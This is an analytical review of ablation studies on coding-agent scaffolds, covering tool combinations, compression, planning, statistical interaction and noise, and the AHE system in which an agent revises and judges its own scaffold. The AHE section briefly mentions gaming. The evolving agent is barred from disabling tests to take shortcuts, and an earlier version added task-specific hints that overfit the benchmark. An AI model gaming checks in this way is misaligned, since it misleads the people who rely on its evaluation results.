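The effect of search does change sign when measured by the share of translations that compile. In the follow-up, search raises that share by 24.4 points without feedback and lowers it by 5.1 points with feedback (95% interval −8.6 to −1.8). A developer who tracked only compilation would conclude that search harms an agent that has feedback.

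That conclusion would probably be wrong. With feedback on, search also reduces by 8.1 points the share of translations that compile but have the wrong meaning, and the share of faithful ones rises slightly. The 24-step limit may explain the lost compilations, since searches use up steps.

Feedback combines two components, a tool and a gate, which Ho and colleagues counted separately in their simulator study. The compiler checks drafts, but the scaffold also ends a run as soon as a draft compiles and doesn't let the agent declare success while its latest check has failed. The stopping rule may explain why feedback produces so many unfaithful translations. Adding feedback to the bare model yields 149 more translations that compile but only 82 more that are faithful. An agent that has to stop at its first successful compilation has no chance to reconsider the meaning. Search might help by making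 that first success more likely to be faithful, but testing this would require a version of feedback without the stopping rule.

### The loop missing from the baseline

For the no-tool cell, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2's one-shot translation instead of an agent, reasoning that a loop with no tools to call reduces to ordinary text generation. But a model in a loop could still reread and revise its draft. The measured effect of adding the first tool therefore includes any effect of adding the loop.

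As in Liu's study, the shared baseline affects every interaction. If the loop alone added x points, the correct pairwise interactions would all be x/2 higher and the three-way interaction would be x lower. The translator-only agent has the loop and scores 4.8 points above the baseline, so x is at most about 5 unless the translator lowers the score. At that limit, feedback × search would be about −8.8 instead of −11.1.

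A cleaner estimate, using only the four scaffolds with the translator, all of which have the loop, is −9.8 points, with a standard error of about 4.7. The follow-up's estimate for the same comparison is −8.4. So the overlap between search and feedback probably isn't an artifact of the baseline, though the evidence is weaker without the one-shot cell.

The design also can't show the strongest dependence in this agent. Compiler feedback is useless without a loop, because the error arrives after the model has finished its only response. Measuring that interaction would require testing an agent with the loop but no tools, and a one-shot model with compiler feedback. The one-shot model's score must equal the baseline, so there is no need to run that test.

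An agent with a feedback loop still has to use the feedback. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), a study of program repair, only 80 of Claude Code's 164 attempts to reproduce a bug returned information that helped locate it. After running a test, Claude Code changed its code in 67.5% of cases and OpenAI's Codex in 31.0%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 92% of successful command-line runs responded to an error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. Task difficulty may explain part of that gap, since errors on harder tasks could be both harder to act on and more likely to be fatal. Lean's compiler gives unusually good feedback, so the 32-point effect may not carry over to tools with vaguer error messages.

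#### Other models

Zhang and colleagues also ran the full agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models reached similar scores, and the paper concludes that compiler feedback dominates regardless of the model. These runs can't show that, because all three tools were on. Nobody has published results for the other tool combinations with the two added models.

Newer models need the tools much less. In the follow-up, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the 227 statements in one shot, with 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiling. GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each, compared with 59.0% from the GPT-5.2 agent with all three tools. A review classified only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors, so this benchmark could hardly show whether a tool helps them. However, the textbooks are public, and both models may have seen the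 statements in training.

### Restricting an agent to one tool

Developers also disagree about how many tools a coding agent needs. SWE-agent's designers argued for specialized commands, mini-SWE-agent does well with only a shell, and several companies have reported large savings from having the model write code that calls other tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared the three approaches on two kinds of task with two agents.

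The first scaffold keeps the agent's default tools, including its file editor. The second removes the editing tools but keeps the shell and read-only browsing. The third has a single tool, execute_code, which runs Python or shell commands in a session that persists between calls.

The computation tasks are 93 self-contained problems, such as processing a dataset, and a hidden program grades the output. The modification tasks are 100 SWE-bench issues, which require editing an existing repository. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each ran every task three times per scaffold. The table compares execute_code with the cheaper of the other two scaffolds.

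| Tasks | Agent | Change in pass rate | Change in cost | p-value for cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | 0.0 points | −24.6% | < 0.001 |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% | 0.25 |
| Modification | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% | 0.12 |
| Modification | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% | < 0.001 |

None of the pass-rate differences is significant. The restriction clearly saves money in two of the four cases, and the only increase in cost is not significant. For Claude Code, execute_code was cheaper on 44 of the 100 modification tasks, but its average cost was higher, which Yang, Yu and Desell attribute to the nature of the tasks rather than to a few outliers.

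However, effects can interact without changing sign. The effect on Claude Code's cost differs by 39 percentage points between the two kinds of task, and on modification tasks it differs by 34 points between the two agents. Gaps this large suggest real interactions, but Yang, Yu and Desell test only whether each effect differs from zero, not whether the effects differ from each other. The comparison scaffold also changes, from the shell version on computation tasks to the default tools on modification tasks.

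Output tokens give clearer evidence that the effect of execute_code depends on the task. With the tool, Claude Code wrote 39.9% more tokens on modification tasks (p < 0.001), probably because every edit has to be written as a script, and 2.9% fewer on computation tasks (p = 0.75). Yang, Yu and Desell found that the extra output grew with the amount of editing. On the 49 modification tasks that Claude Code usually solved with every scaffold, output rose 44.2% but cost rose only 4.1%. Most of the extra cost came from long runs on tasks that at least one scaffold failed.

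Codex saved money on modification tasks for a different reason. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, because one script could do the work of several commands, and its scripts returned less unwanted text. Removing the editing tools while keeping the shell raised Codex's cost by 4.8% (p = 0.005), so simply having fewer tools didn't help. Switching from that setup to execute_code lowered the cost by about 24%, calculated from the published ratios. A developer who removed tools in stages and required a saving at each stage would have stopped before reaching the cheapest scaffold.

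Yang, Yu and Desell attribute the contrast between Claude Code and Codex to agent design, but the two agents also use different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of the model. The restriction on Codex was only an instruction in the prompt, though a check of 110 runs found few violations.

### What a tool can do and how it is presented

All three scaffolds in that study can run code and change files, so they differ mainly in how they present those abilities to the model. Many ablations change both the abilities and how they are presented. For instance, removing a semantic search tool takes away its index of the code and the option of asking a question in plain English.

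Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to vary only the presentation. They started with an agent that had just a shell and built five alternatives that could do roughly the same things:

- simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files
- a plain-English search tool, which passes the question to a second copy of the model that uses ordinary shell searches
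- Python code in place of tool calls
- a tool for recording hypotheses
- a scratchpad

Three models each attempted 65 repository issues ten times with each interface, for 11,700 runs in total. Each model solved a similar share of the issues with every interface, but other behavior changed.

Plain-English search increased the share of relevant files that the agents read by 4.6 to 6.4 points, even though it had no index or other new source of information. Researchers ablating a commercial semantic search tool could easily credit that gain to the index. The agents also read more irrelevant files. The scratchpad and the hypothesis tool had little effect, much like Liu's memory block once the agent had search.

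Simple file commands made every model more consistent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the weakest of the three, the estimated chance of solving an issue nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. The gains for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 1.4 and 3.1 points. Xu and colleagues attribute Qwen's larger gain to its frequent mistakes with the shell. Its broken edits fell from 1.64 per run to 0.19, and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01.

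The same file commands cut Qwen's input tokens by 32% but raised those of Kimi and Claude by 20% each. The stronger models often combined several operations in one shell command, and the file commands split that work into more steps. Each step sends the whole history to the model again, so extra steps add many input tokens. Xu and colleagues give no intervals for these changes, but the explanation fits the step counts, which fell for Qwen and rose for the other two.

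Replacing the shell with Python reduced the number of steps for all three models, including Claude, from 80 to 55. Claude Code cost more under execute_code, but the two studies used different baselines. Xu and colleagues compared Python with a bare shell, while Yang, Yu and Desell compared execute_code on those tasks with a full set of tools that included an editor. Whether writing code saves money therefore depends partly on what it replaces.

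The distinction also helps explain the Lean result. Without compiler feedback, search is the agent's only access to Lean, so it adds a new ability. With feedback, the agent can already test a name by compiling a draft that uses it, so the same component's symbol lookup mostly makes this check more convenient.

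## NanoHarness: five coding-agent components added singly and together

The Lean agent had three tools, few enough for its developers to run every combination. Hu and colleagues studied five larger components of coding agents and ran only some of the combinations. They added each component alone to a minimal scaffold, then added all five at once to make a scaffold they call NanoHarness. This design can show whether the separate effects add up to the combined effect, but not which components interact. The agents' step counts suggest that some components do interact.

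### The five components

NanoHarness starts from mini-SWE-agent, with its single shell tool, and adds a simple version of each component:

- The tool registry adds commands for reading, writing and editing files and for finding them by name.
- Context compression saves long tool outputs to a file and shows the model only a preview. If the history still grows too long, it trims older messages and, as a last resort, has a model summarize them.
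- Planning gives the agent a to-do list of up to ten items and reminds it to keep the list current.
- Subagents are separate runs, each with a fresh history and a restricted set of tools, that work in the same folder and return a report to the main agent.
- Lazy skills are six short guides, such as one on diagnosing build failures. The model sees only a list of them until it asks to load one.

There are two sets of subagents. The general set covers the usual stages of software development: requirements, architecture, code, tests and repairs. The task-specific subagents study how the target program behaves, compare the new program with it, and review the submission.

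In each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks, the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent can run the original to see what it does, and its score is the share of tests that its version passes. Hu and colleagues ran every configuration with Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### The separate effects and their sum

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
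| Nothing (score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Tool registry | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Planning | small gain | small gain |
| Lazy skills | smaller gain | larger gain |
| General subagents | loss | loss |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Hu and colleagues point out that the combined gain isn't the sum of the individual gains. This is clearly true if the sum includes only the components that helped, since tools and task-specific subagents would together add 10.5 points for Qwen and 8.0 for DeepSeek. But an additive model must also count losses, and including compression reduces these sums to 5.6 and 4.2 points. Everything else therefore accounts for only 1.8 and 2.1 points of the combined gain.

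"Everything else" includes planning, skills, all the interactions and perhaps general subagents. Hu and colleagues say the full version contains all components, and they mention general subagents when discussing its overhead, so it probably has both general and task-specific subagents. If it has only the task-specific ones, the interactions can't sum to more than 1.8 and 2.1 points, because planning and skills each helped on their own.

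The scores are too noisy to settle whether that total is positive, negative or zero. For k components, the departure from additivity is

D = f(all) − Σ f(i alone) + (k − 1) f(none)

The baseline score enters D four times if there are five components, and five times if the two sets of subagents count separately. If chance moves each score by about 1 point, which is in line with repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, D has a standard error of √22, or about 4.7 points, with five components. Hu and colleagues report no intervals or repeated runs.

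Even an exact value of zero wouldn't rule out interactions, because D is the sum of all of them. Five components have ten pairwise interactions and 16 of higher order, and these can cancel. Two very different accounts fit the Qwen scores:

- Compression still costs about 4.9 points in the full scaffold. Removing it would raise the score to about 55, well above the 51.7 and 52.3 that Qwen achieves in the commercial-style scaffolds OpenCode and Claude Code.
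- Compression does no harm in the full scaffold, but the useful components overlap (or general subagents do harm), so the total is no higher.

One more run, the full scaffold without compression, would distinguish between them. Hu and colleagues ran no such leave-one-out test, and no pairs.

The skills and the task-specific subagents may overlap. One of the six skills contains instructions to generate edge cases and compare how the programs behave, and another contains instructions to review the submission. Two of the task-specific subagents do much the same jobs.

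### Step counts as evidence of interaction

Compression changed the agents' behavior so much that the records of what they did are more informative than the scores. The last two rows of this table are calculated by adding each component's separate change to the baseline.

| Scaffold | Qwen steps | DeepSeek steps | Qwen prompt tokens | DeepSeek prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 104 | 142 | 4.0M | 10.1M |
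| Tools | 106 | 164 | 4.3M | 12.0M |
| Planning | 102 | 141 | 4.8M | 10.4M |
| Skills | 109 | 148 | 4.5M | 10.4M |
| Compression | 62 | 54 | 1.8M | 2.3M |
| Task-specific subagents | 141 | 190 | 4.3M | 9.1M |
| General subagents | 99 | 170 | 4.4M | 15.3M |
| All components | 134 | 204 | 4.6M | 10.8M |
| Sum, without general subagents | 103 | 128 | 3.8M | 4.0M |
| Sum, with general subagents | 98 | 156 | 4.2M | 9.2M |

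Compression alone cut Qwen's steps by 41% and DeepSeek's by 62%. The full scaffold includes compression, yet its runs were longer than the baseline's, by 28% for Qwen and 43% for DeepSeek. Both models took far more steps with it than either sum predicts. Noise in the baseline could explain this only if the baseline averages were off by at least 7 steps for Qwen and 9 for DeepSeek, which seems unlikely over 200 tasks. Multiplying the percentage changes instead of adding the steps makes Qwen's discrepancy larger, since it predicts a run 16% to 20% shorter than the baseline.

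So some components must interact in their effect on run length. Compression seems the most likely one, because subagents keep their own histories and return only reports, which leaves the main agent with less output to compress. The submission reviewer might also stop an agent from finishing too early. These are guesses, and a change in run length may not change the score by the same amount.

The summarizer may have had little to do with the shorter runs. Hu and colleagues set the compression budget at 350,000 tokens, but the baseline prompts averaged only about 38,000 tokens per step for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek. Replacing long outputs with previews or compactions requested by the agent could have had a larger effect.

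More activity didn't reliably produce a better program. With DeepSeek, general subagents raised the number of tool calls by 83% and lowered the score, while task-specific subagents raised calls by 73% and improved the score. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to better-directed testing. In one task, the plain agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the full scaffold ran it 43 times and passed 68%. In another, the plain agent ran it 3 times and scored 62%, while the full scaffold ran it 45 times and scored 75%. These two tasks were chosen as examples, but across all tasks Qwen with task-specific subagents was also less likely to test the program far too much or far too little.

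### Eight modules with no combined run

Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, tested more components but reported even less about how they combine. They write a scaffold's strategy in ordinary English, and a shared program carries it out by starting and supervising agents. Using GPT-5.4-mini, they added eight modules to a basic scaffold, one at a time, and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

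| Module | SWE-bench Verified | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scaffold (pass rate) | 73.0% | 44.4% |
| State kept in files | +2.6 | +13.9 |
| Evidence required for answers | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Separate verifier | +0.2 | +8.4 |
| Self-evolution (guided retries) | +5.8 | +8.4 |
| Several candidate solutions | −1.6 | +2.8 |
| Dynamic orchestration | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Context compression | −1.0 | −8.3 |
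| Memory in a text file | −2.8 | +5.6 |

If these effects were additive, a scaffold with every helpful module would solve 86% of the coding tasks and 89% of the desktop tasks. Pan and colleagues report no run that combines modules, so this prediction can't be checked against their results.

The evidence that effects change sign between benchmarks is also weak. Every OSWorld score is a multiple of 1/36, which suggests that the test had 36 tasks, so the 5.6-point gain from memory amounts to two tasks and the loss from compression to three. On the 500 coding tasks, even the 5.8-point gain from self-evolution, the largest of eight, is only about two standard errors if the runs are independent.

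### Compression when the context window is small

Compression lowered the score in both of these studies, but neither shows its effect when a run would otherwise exceed the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can read at once. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied that limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Without compression, a run that exceeded the limit failed.

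On SWE-bench Verified, compression of any kind raised the average pass rate by 35.7 points with the smallest context window and by 2.7 points with the largest. The share of uncompressed runs that overflowed fell from 79% with the smallest window to 9% with the largest. A developer who tested compression only on a model with a large window would see the harm from lost information and almost none of the benefit.

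Their data also contain a complete two-by-two comparison, although Fan and colleagues don't analyze it as one. One method replaces old tool outputs with short stubs and lets the model retrieve the originals. The other has the model summarize old messages. These are the pass rates with a 32,000-token window, with interactions calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Neither | Stubs | Summaries | Both | Interaction | Interaction at 128,000 |
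|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 20.8% | 23.8% | 21.2% | −14.0 | +0.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 11.4% | 42.2% | 39.6% | 42.2% | −28.2 | −5.0 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 53.6% | 58.4% | 55.6% | −50.0 | −7.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 12.6% | 66.2% | 63.2% | 63.8% | −53.0 | +2.4 |

With 500 tasks, each interaction has a standard error of about 4 points or less, so the overlap at 32,000 tokens is far beyond noise for every model except the smallest, where it is still more than three standard errors. It is almost complete redundancy. Either method keeps a run from overflowing, and once one has done so, the other has little left to contribute. (The combined version also starts making stubs earlier, so the match between the four scaffolds isn't perfect.)

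For the 550B model, leave-one-out tests would be misleading. Removing stubs raises the pass rate by 2.8 points and removing summaries lowers it by 2.0, so either looks safe to delete, but removing both lowers it by 49.2 points. With a context window four times as large, removing both would lower it by only 6 points.

### Planning and tools in weaker and stronger models

Fan and colleagues also removed planning and separately replaced a set of file and search tools with a bare shell. The table gives the effect of having each component, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

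| Model | Planning, SWE-bench Verified | Planning, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tools, SWE-bench Verified | Tools, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | +11.6* | +4.5 | +15.0* | +10.1* |
| Nemotron-3 120B | −2.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +4.5 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | −2.0 | −1.1 | −3.6* | −5.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | −0.4 | −2.2 | +23.2* | −6.7 |

The tools helped the smallest Nemotron and hurt the largest on the same 500 issues. Both effects are significant, which makes this sign change unusually well supported. Capability doesn't fully explain it, because the tools also helped Mistral, which solved 45% of the issues without them and nearly 69% with them, slightly more than the largest Nemotron.

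Much of the tools' benefit came from preventing runs from ending early. Without them, the smallest model's calls to nonexistent tools ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. Removing the tools might have done much less harm if the scaffold had responded to such calls with an error message, so the tools' value probably also depends on error handling, which was the same in every run. Mistral failed differently on SWE-bench, where it edited no files in a third of its shell-only runs, compared with 1% of its runs with the tools.

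Planning likewise kept the smallest model working, reducing the share of its runs that ended without an edit from 69% to 28%. In the largest Nemotron and Mistral models, planning mostly cut repeated checks after an edit, which lowered the cost of a SWE-bench task by about 30% without significantly changing accuracy. Planning's effects on the smallest and largest Nemotron differ by 13.6 points, or about three and a half standard errors.

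Liu found that planning hurt a small model, but planning in that study was a paragraph in the prompt of an agent limited to four steps. The NanoHarness component has the same name but is rather different: a stored list in an agent that can take 300 steps.

### Issue repair and open-ended work

The gains for weaker models don't carry over to every kind of task. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode on three benchmarks with ten models, for a total of 60 configurations. On issue repair, OpenCode's lead shrank with stronger Qwen models, but on ProgramBench only the strongest models consistently gained from it. Similarly, on GitTaskBench, where an agent has to use an existing repository to carry out a task, OpenCode helped only from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onward.

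Hu and colleagues think issue repair follows a familiar routine that developers may have trained newer models on directly, so the scaffold has less to add. Building a program or working out how to use a repository is more open-ended. A complex scaffold offers more ways to approach such work, but only a capable model can use them well.

The explanation is reasonable, but 54 GitTaskBench tasks and a sample of 70 from ProgramBench are too few to show where the pattern changes. Hu and colleagues also didn't test the interaction statistically. Even on the 300 issue-repair tasks, the narrowing of Qwen's gap is well within the noise if the runs are independent. Weak models may also have been so far from completing the open-ended tasks that no scaffold could have helped them much.

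The step limit on ProgramBench could also favor OpenCode with stronger models. ProgramBench normally allows 1,000 steps, but Hu and colleagues allowed 300 to save money. A model that combines several tool calls in one step can do more within that limit. On the issue-repair tasks, Qwen3.7-Max made about two calls per step under OpenCode and one under mini-SWE-agent.

Other comparisons also show no steady relationship with capability. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) found no consistent trend in scaffold sensitivity across model tiers, though each tier had only one model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* estimates that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds suit particular models. The size of the scaffold effect also depends on the outcome measured. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran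 two models in three scaffolds. Pass rates for the same model were within 8 points of each other, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

### A formal test on GAIA

Starace directly tested the interaction between scaffold and model in a preregistered study. Starace ran five models in each of three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts per question. The first scaffold was a simple loop. The second had a planner, an actor and a rater that could send the answer back for more work. The third wrote a plan and then executed it, with no rater.

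The analysis compared two statistical models. The first assumes that each scaffold has the same effect, in log-odds, on every language model, and the second lets the effects differ. The second fitted far better (χ² = 83 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). The test accounts for differences in question difficulty but not for a particular language model's tendency to get the same result each time it attempts the same question, so the p-value is probably too small. But even if all three attempts at a question always had the same result, the statistic would fall to roughly a third of its value and p would still be below 0.001.

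The largest gap, 28 points, was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. But that gap is between the simple loop and the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and these two also differed in their tools. The loop had a full web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor.

The other two scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them is a better test of structure. These are their scores on the 86 harder questions, with 95% intervals for the differences in percentage points:

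| Model | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6% | 22.5% | −20.2 [−28.7, −11.6] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 59.7% | −2.3 [−9.7, +4.7] |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.8% | 65.5% | −4.3 [−10.5, +1.6] |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% | +10.9 [+3.5, +18.6] |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% | +4.3 [−0.8, +8.9] |

The better scaffold for Haiku is the worse one for Gemini, and the interval for each model's difference excludes zero. A software fault made some Claude runs fail, and these scores count those failures as wrong answers. Excluding them widens Haiku's difference to −26.2 points, so the fault doesn't explain the reversal. The data don't show whether the rater, the repeated planning or something else makes the two models differ.

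#### A stopping rule that suited one model

Pan and colleagues could see the cause in one case. They ran GPT-5.4-mini in a scaffold that an automated search had optimized for Terminal-Bench with Claude Opus 4.6. To finish a task, the agent had to call a completion tool, read a checklist, and call the tool again. GPT-5.4-mini often replied "DONE" in plain text instead of making the second call. The scaffold then canceled the pending completion, warned the model that it hadn't used a tool, and continued.

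Of 89 runs, 66 ran out of time, including 21 in which the agent had already solved the task. The scaffold scored 36.0%. When Pan and colleagues ran the same model in Codex with an English version of the scaffold's strategy, it scored 57.3%. Codex has its own way of ending a run, but changing the whole control loop may have helped in other ways too, so the 21-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the stopping rule alone. Still, a developer testing that rule with GPT-5.4-mini would have had good reason to remove the check, even though the original model could pass it.

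## Agentic Harness Engineering: scaffold revisions made and judged by an agent

The scaffold that suited Claude Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4-mini came from an automated search. Such a search repeatedly changes a scaffold and tests the result, so it requires a way to identify which changes helped. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave that job to an agent. Over ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, their system, AHE, raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. They also tested four components of the final scaffold separately and concluded that the components interact, but their scores fit an additive model about equally well.

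### One round of the loop

AHE uses three agents, all running GPT-5.4. A coding agent attempts the tasks, a debugger reads the records of its runs, and an evolving agent edits the scaffold. The starting scaffold has only a shell tool and a short system prompt. Each round has six steps:

1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks twice.
2. A script cleans the records, for example by removing duplicate tool output.
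3. From the second round on, AHE compares the results with those of the round before. It checks which of the predictions attached to the latest edits came true, and edits judged to have failed come out of the scaffold.
4. The debugger writes a report on why each task passed or failed, then an overview of all the reports.
5. The evolving agent edits the scaffold's files. For each edit, it records the failure that prompted it, the likely cause, the tasks it should fix and the tasks it might break.
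6. AHE saves each edit separately in a version history, so that it can be undone later.

The evolving agent can change prompts, tools, memory and several other kinds of component, but not the tests, the model's settings or the original prompt rules. This prevents shortcuts such as disabling a test or giving the model more time to reason.

Lin and colleagues describe the removal of failed edits as automatic, but the evolving agent's instructions let it choose whether to keep an edit, improve it, or remove it and try a different kind of component. Co-author Shichun Liu (2026) writes in a blog post about the project that the agent removes changes it finds harmful in its own "holistic review". So an agent both writes the revisions and plays a large part in judging them.

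### How much of the gain is real

The 77.0% score is from round 8, the highest of the ten rounds, so it probably includes some luck. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated runs on 500 coding tasks, most of the run-to-run standard deviations were between 1.0 and 1.8 points. If Terminal-Bench tasks are about as variable, the standard deviation is 2.4 to 4.3 points for a single run of 89 tasks and 1.7 to 3.0 points for an average of two runs.

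By that estimate, the 7.3-point gain is between 1.7 and 3.1 standard errors, without correcting for having picked the best round. Among ten equally good scaffolds, the highest score would typically be 2.6 to 4.6 points above that scaffold's true pass rate.

The test conditions add further uncertainty. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic reports that limits on memory and processing power alone moved scores on this benchmark by 6 points. It advises skepticism about leads below 3 points unless the test conditions match. AHE used the same kind of sandbox throughout, which should help, but Anthropic also noticed scores varying with the time of day. (Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since recalibrated each task's limits using Anthropic's method.)

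New runs of the finished scaffold are better evidence of a real gain. It beat the starting scaffold by 5.1, 6.3 and 10.1 points with three other models, and by 2.3 points with GPT-5.4 at each of two other reasoning settings. The average gain is 5.2 points, which luck in round 8 can't explain. But all of these runs used the 89 tasks that had guided the edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished scaffold solved 378 of 500 tasks, compared with 376 for the starting one, and used 12% fewer tokens.

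Shichun Liu also describes two earlier versions of AHE. The first used only 30 hard tasks, and the number solved moved between 16 and 20 over ten rounds without a lasting rise. The evolving agent had added hints for particular tasks, such as a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers. The second version used all 89 tasks and told the agent to prefer changes in code to changes in the prompt. Its score stalled at 75.3%. The final version removed this human guidance, and its best score was 1.5 tasks higher. Shichun Liu concludes that the guidance had held the agent back, but the gain is small, and the final version also ran each task twice.

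#### An independent retest

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran AHE on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, for up to five rounds with one run per task. They disabled a helper agent that searches the web for the designs of high-scoring coding agents, to measure only what the loop learned from feedback.

GPT-5.4's score rose from 75.9% to 78.6% when the loop could see test results, but fell from 75.3% to 69.7% when Wang and colleagues hid them. Without test results, the evolving agent could not reliably tell whether an edit had worked. Making five attempts with the starting scaffold and letting the model choose the best one reached 79.2%, also without test results.

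Wang and colleagues then developed scaffolds on 45 tasks, chose among them using another 10, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% with both the old scaffold and the new one, and the average over three models also stayed at 63.2%. They see this as a sign of severe overfitting. It isn't evidence of a general improvement, but by the same noise estimate the average change has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so a true gain of 4 points is still possible. The loop also had about half as many tasks to learn from, and Shichun Liu had already found that a small set of tasks encourages task-specific edits.

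### Swapping in one component at a time

Lin and colleagues took four components from the finished scaffold and put each one into the starting scaffold by itself:

- The memory is a file of 12 lessons about easily missed requirements, such as performance margins.
- The tool component is a shell tool that has grown to 1,364 lines. It shows the agent relevant hints from nearby files and blocks commands that would damage finished work.
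- The middleware is code that runs between the agent's steps. It warns about risky behavior and forces a check before the agent finishes.
- The system prompt contains 79 lines of general working rules.

The task counts in this table come from converting the published percentages. The additive prediction is the starting scaffold's score plus the separate effect of each component.

| Scaffold | Pass rate | Tasks solved (of 89) | Easy (of 4) | Medium (of 55) | Hard (of 30) |
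|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 69.7% | 62 | 3.5 | 43 | 15.5 |
| Memory only | 75.3% | 67 | 2 | 46 | 19 |
| Tools only | 73.0% | 65 | 3 | 48 | 14 |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | 64 | 4 | 45 | 15 |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | 60 | 3 | 43 | 14 |
| Additive prediction | 78.7% | 70 | 1.5 | 53 | 15.5 |
| Full scaffold | 77.0% | 68.5 | 4 | 48.5 | 16 |

Memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, while the system prompt cost 2.3. (Shichun Liu writes that memory alone recovers more than 95% of the total gain, but 5.6 out of 7.3 points is 77%.)

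Lin and colleagues infer that the components interact because the three positive gains sum to 11.1 points and the full scaffold gained only 7.3. But, as with NanoHarness, the sum leaves out a component that hurt, in this case the new system prompt. Including it cuts the predicted gain to 8 tasks. The full scaffold gained 6.5, so the shortfall is 1.5 tasks, or 1.7 percentage points. (Adding the rounded percentages gives a prediction of 78.5% and a gap of 1.5 points.)

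#### The noise in the additive check

The component table doesn't give the number of runs per task, but its scores suggest what it was. Scores from two runs per task often include half-tasks, as they do in the rows for the starting and full scaffolds. In another of the paper's tables, two competing methods have scores in thirds of a task, which implies three runs. The four single-component rows have whole-task scores at every level of difficulty, so Lin and colleagues probably ran each of these scaffolds once.

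If so, each component's effect has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points. Memory's gain is one to two standard errors, and the other three effects are smaller. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a later study of automatically revised scaffolds, treats differences within the standard deviation of repeated runs as null results. Middleware and the system prompt would both count as null by that standard.

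The additive check is noisier still. It uses the same departure from additivity, D, as the NanoHarness check, and with four components the starting scaffold's score counts three times. If s is the standard deviation of a single run, the full scaffold contributes s²/2 to the variance of D, the four single-component scaffolds contribute 4s², and the starting scaffold contributes 9 × s²/2. The total is 9s², so D has a standard error of 3s, or 7 to 13 points. With this much noise, neither the gap of −1.7 points nor the gap of −3.8 points without the system prompt is evidence of interaction. The data are also too noisy to show that the components are additive, since a true interaction of 10 points in either direction would be hard to rule out.

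Interactions of opposite sign could also cancel in the total. Lin and colleagues believe that several components duplicate one another's checks, which would make D negative. They also say that the rules in the system prompt depend on the other components to carry them out, which would make D positive.

#### Medium tasks and the ceiling

The largest shortfall is on medium tasks, where the full scaffold solved 48.5 and the additive prediction is 53. The agent solved 48 with tools alone, so the other three components together added only 0.5 tasks, although memory and middleware added 3 and 2 tasks when each was added alone.

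Redundancy among the components could explain this gap, but so could a ceiling effect. The additive prediction of 53 leaves only two medium tasks unsolved, and more than two may be beyond GPT-5.4 in any of these scaffolds. Adding the effects in log-odds instead lowers the prediction to about 51 tasks and removes nearly half of the gap. The gap is within one standard error on either scale.

#### The account of redundant checks

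On hard tasks, memory alone solved 19 and the full scaffold solved 16. Lin and colleagues explain that memory, middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to verify its work before finishing, so an agent with all three spends its limited time on redundant checks. They give a similar reason why the full scaffold trails Codex on hard tasks, though it trails by only one task.

The hard-task results don't support this explanation, although it is plausible because a task fails if the agent takes more than an hour. If combining the components wasted turns, the full scaffold should solve fewer hard tasks than the separate effects predict. It solved 16, slightly more than the additive prediction of 15.5. Adding only the tools, middleware or system prompt to the starting scaffold reduced the number of hard tasks solved by 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 respectively. Those losses are enough to explain why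 memory does better alone than in the full scaffold, without any interaction between components.

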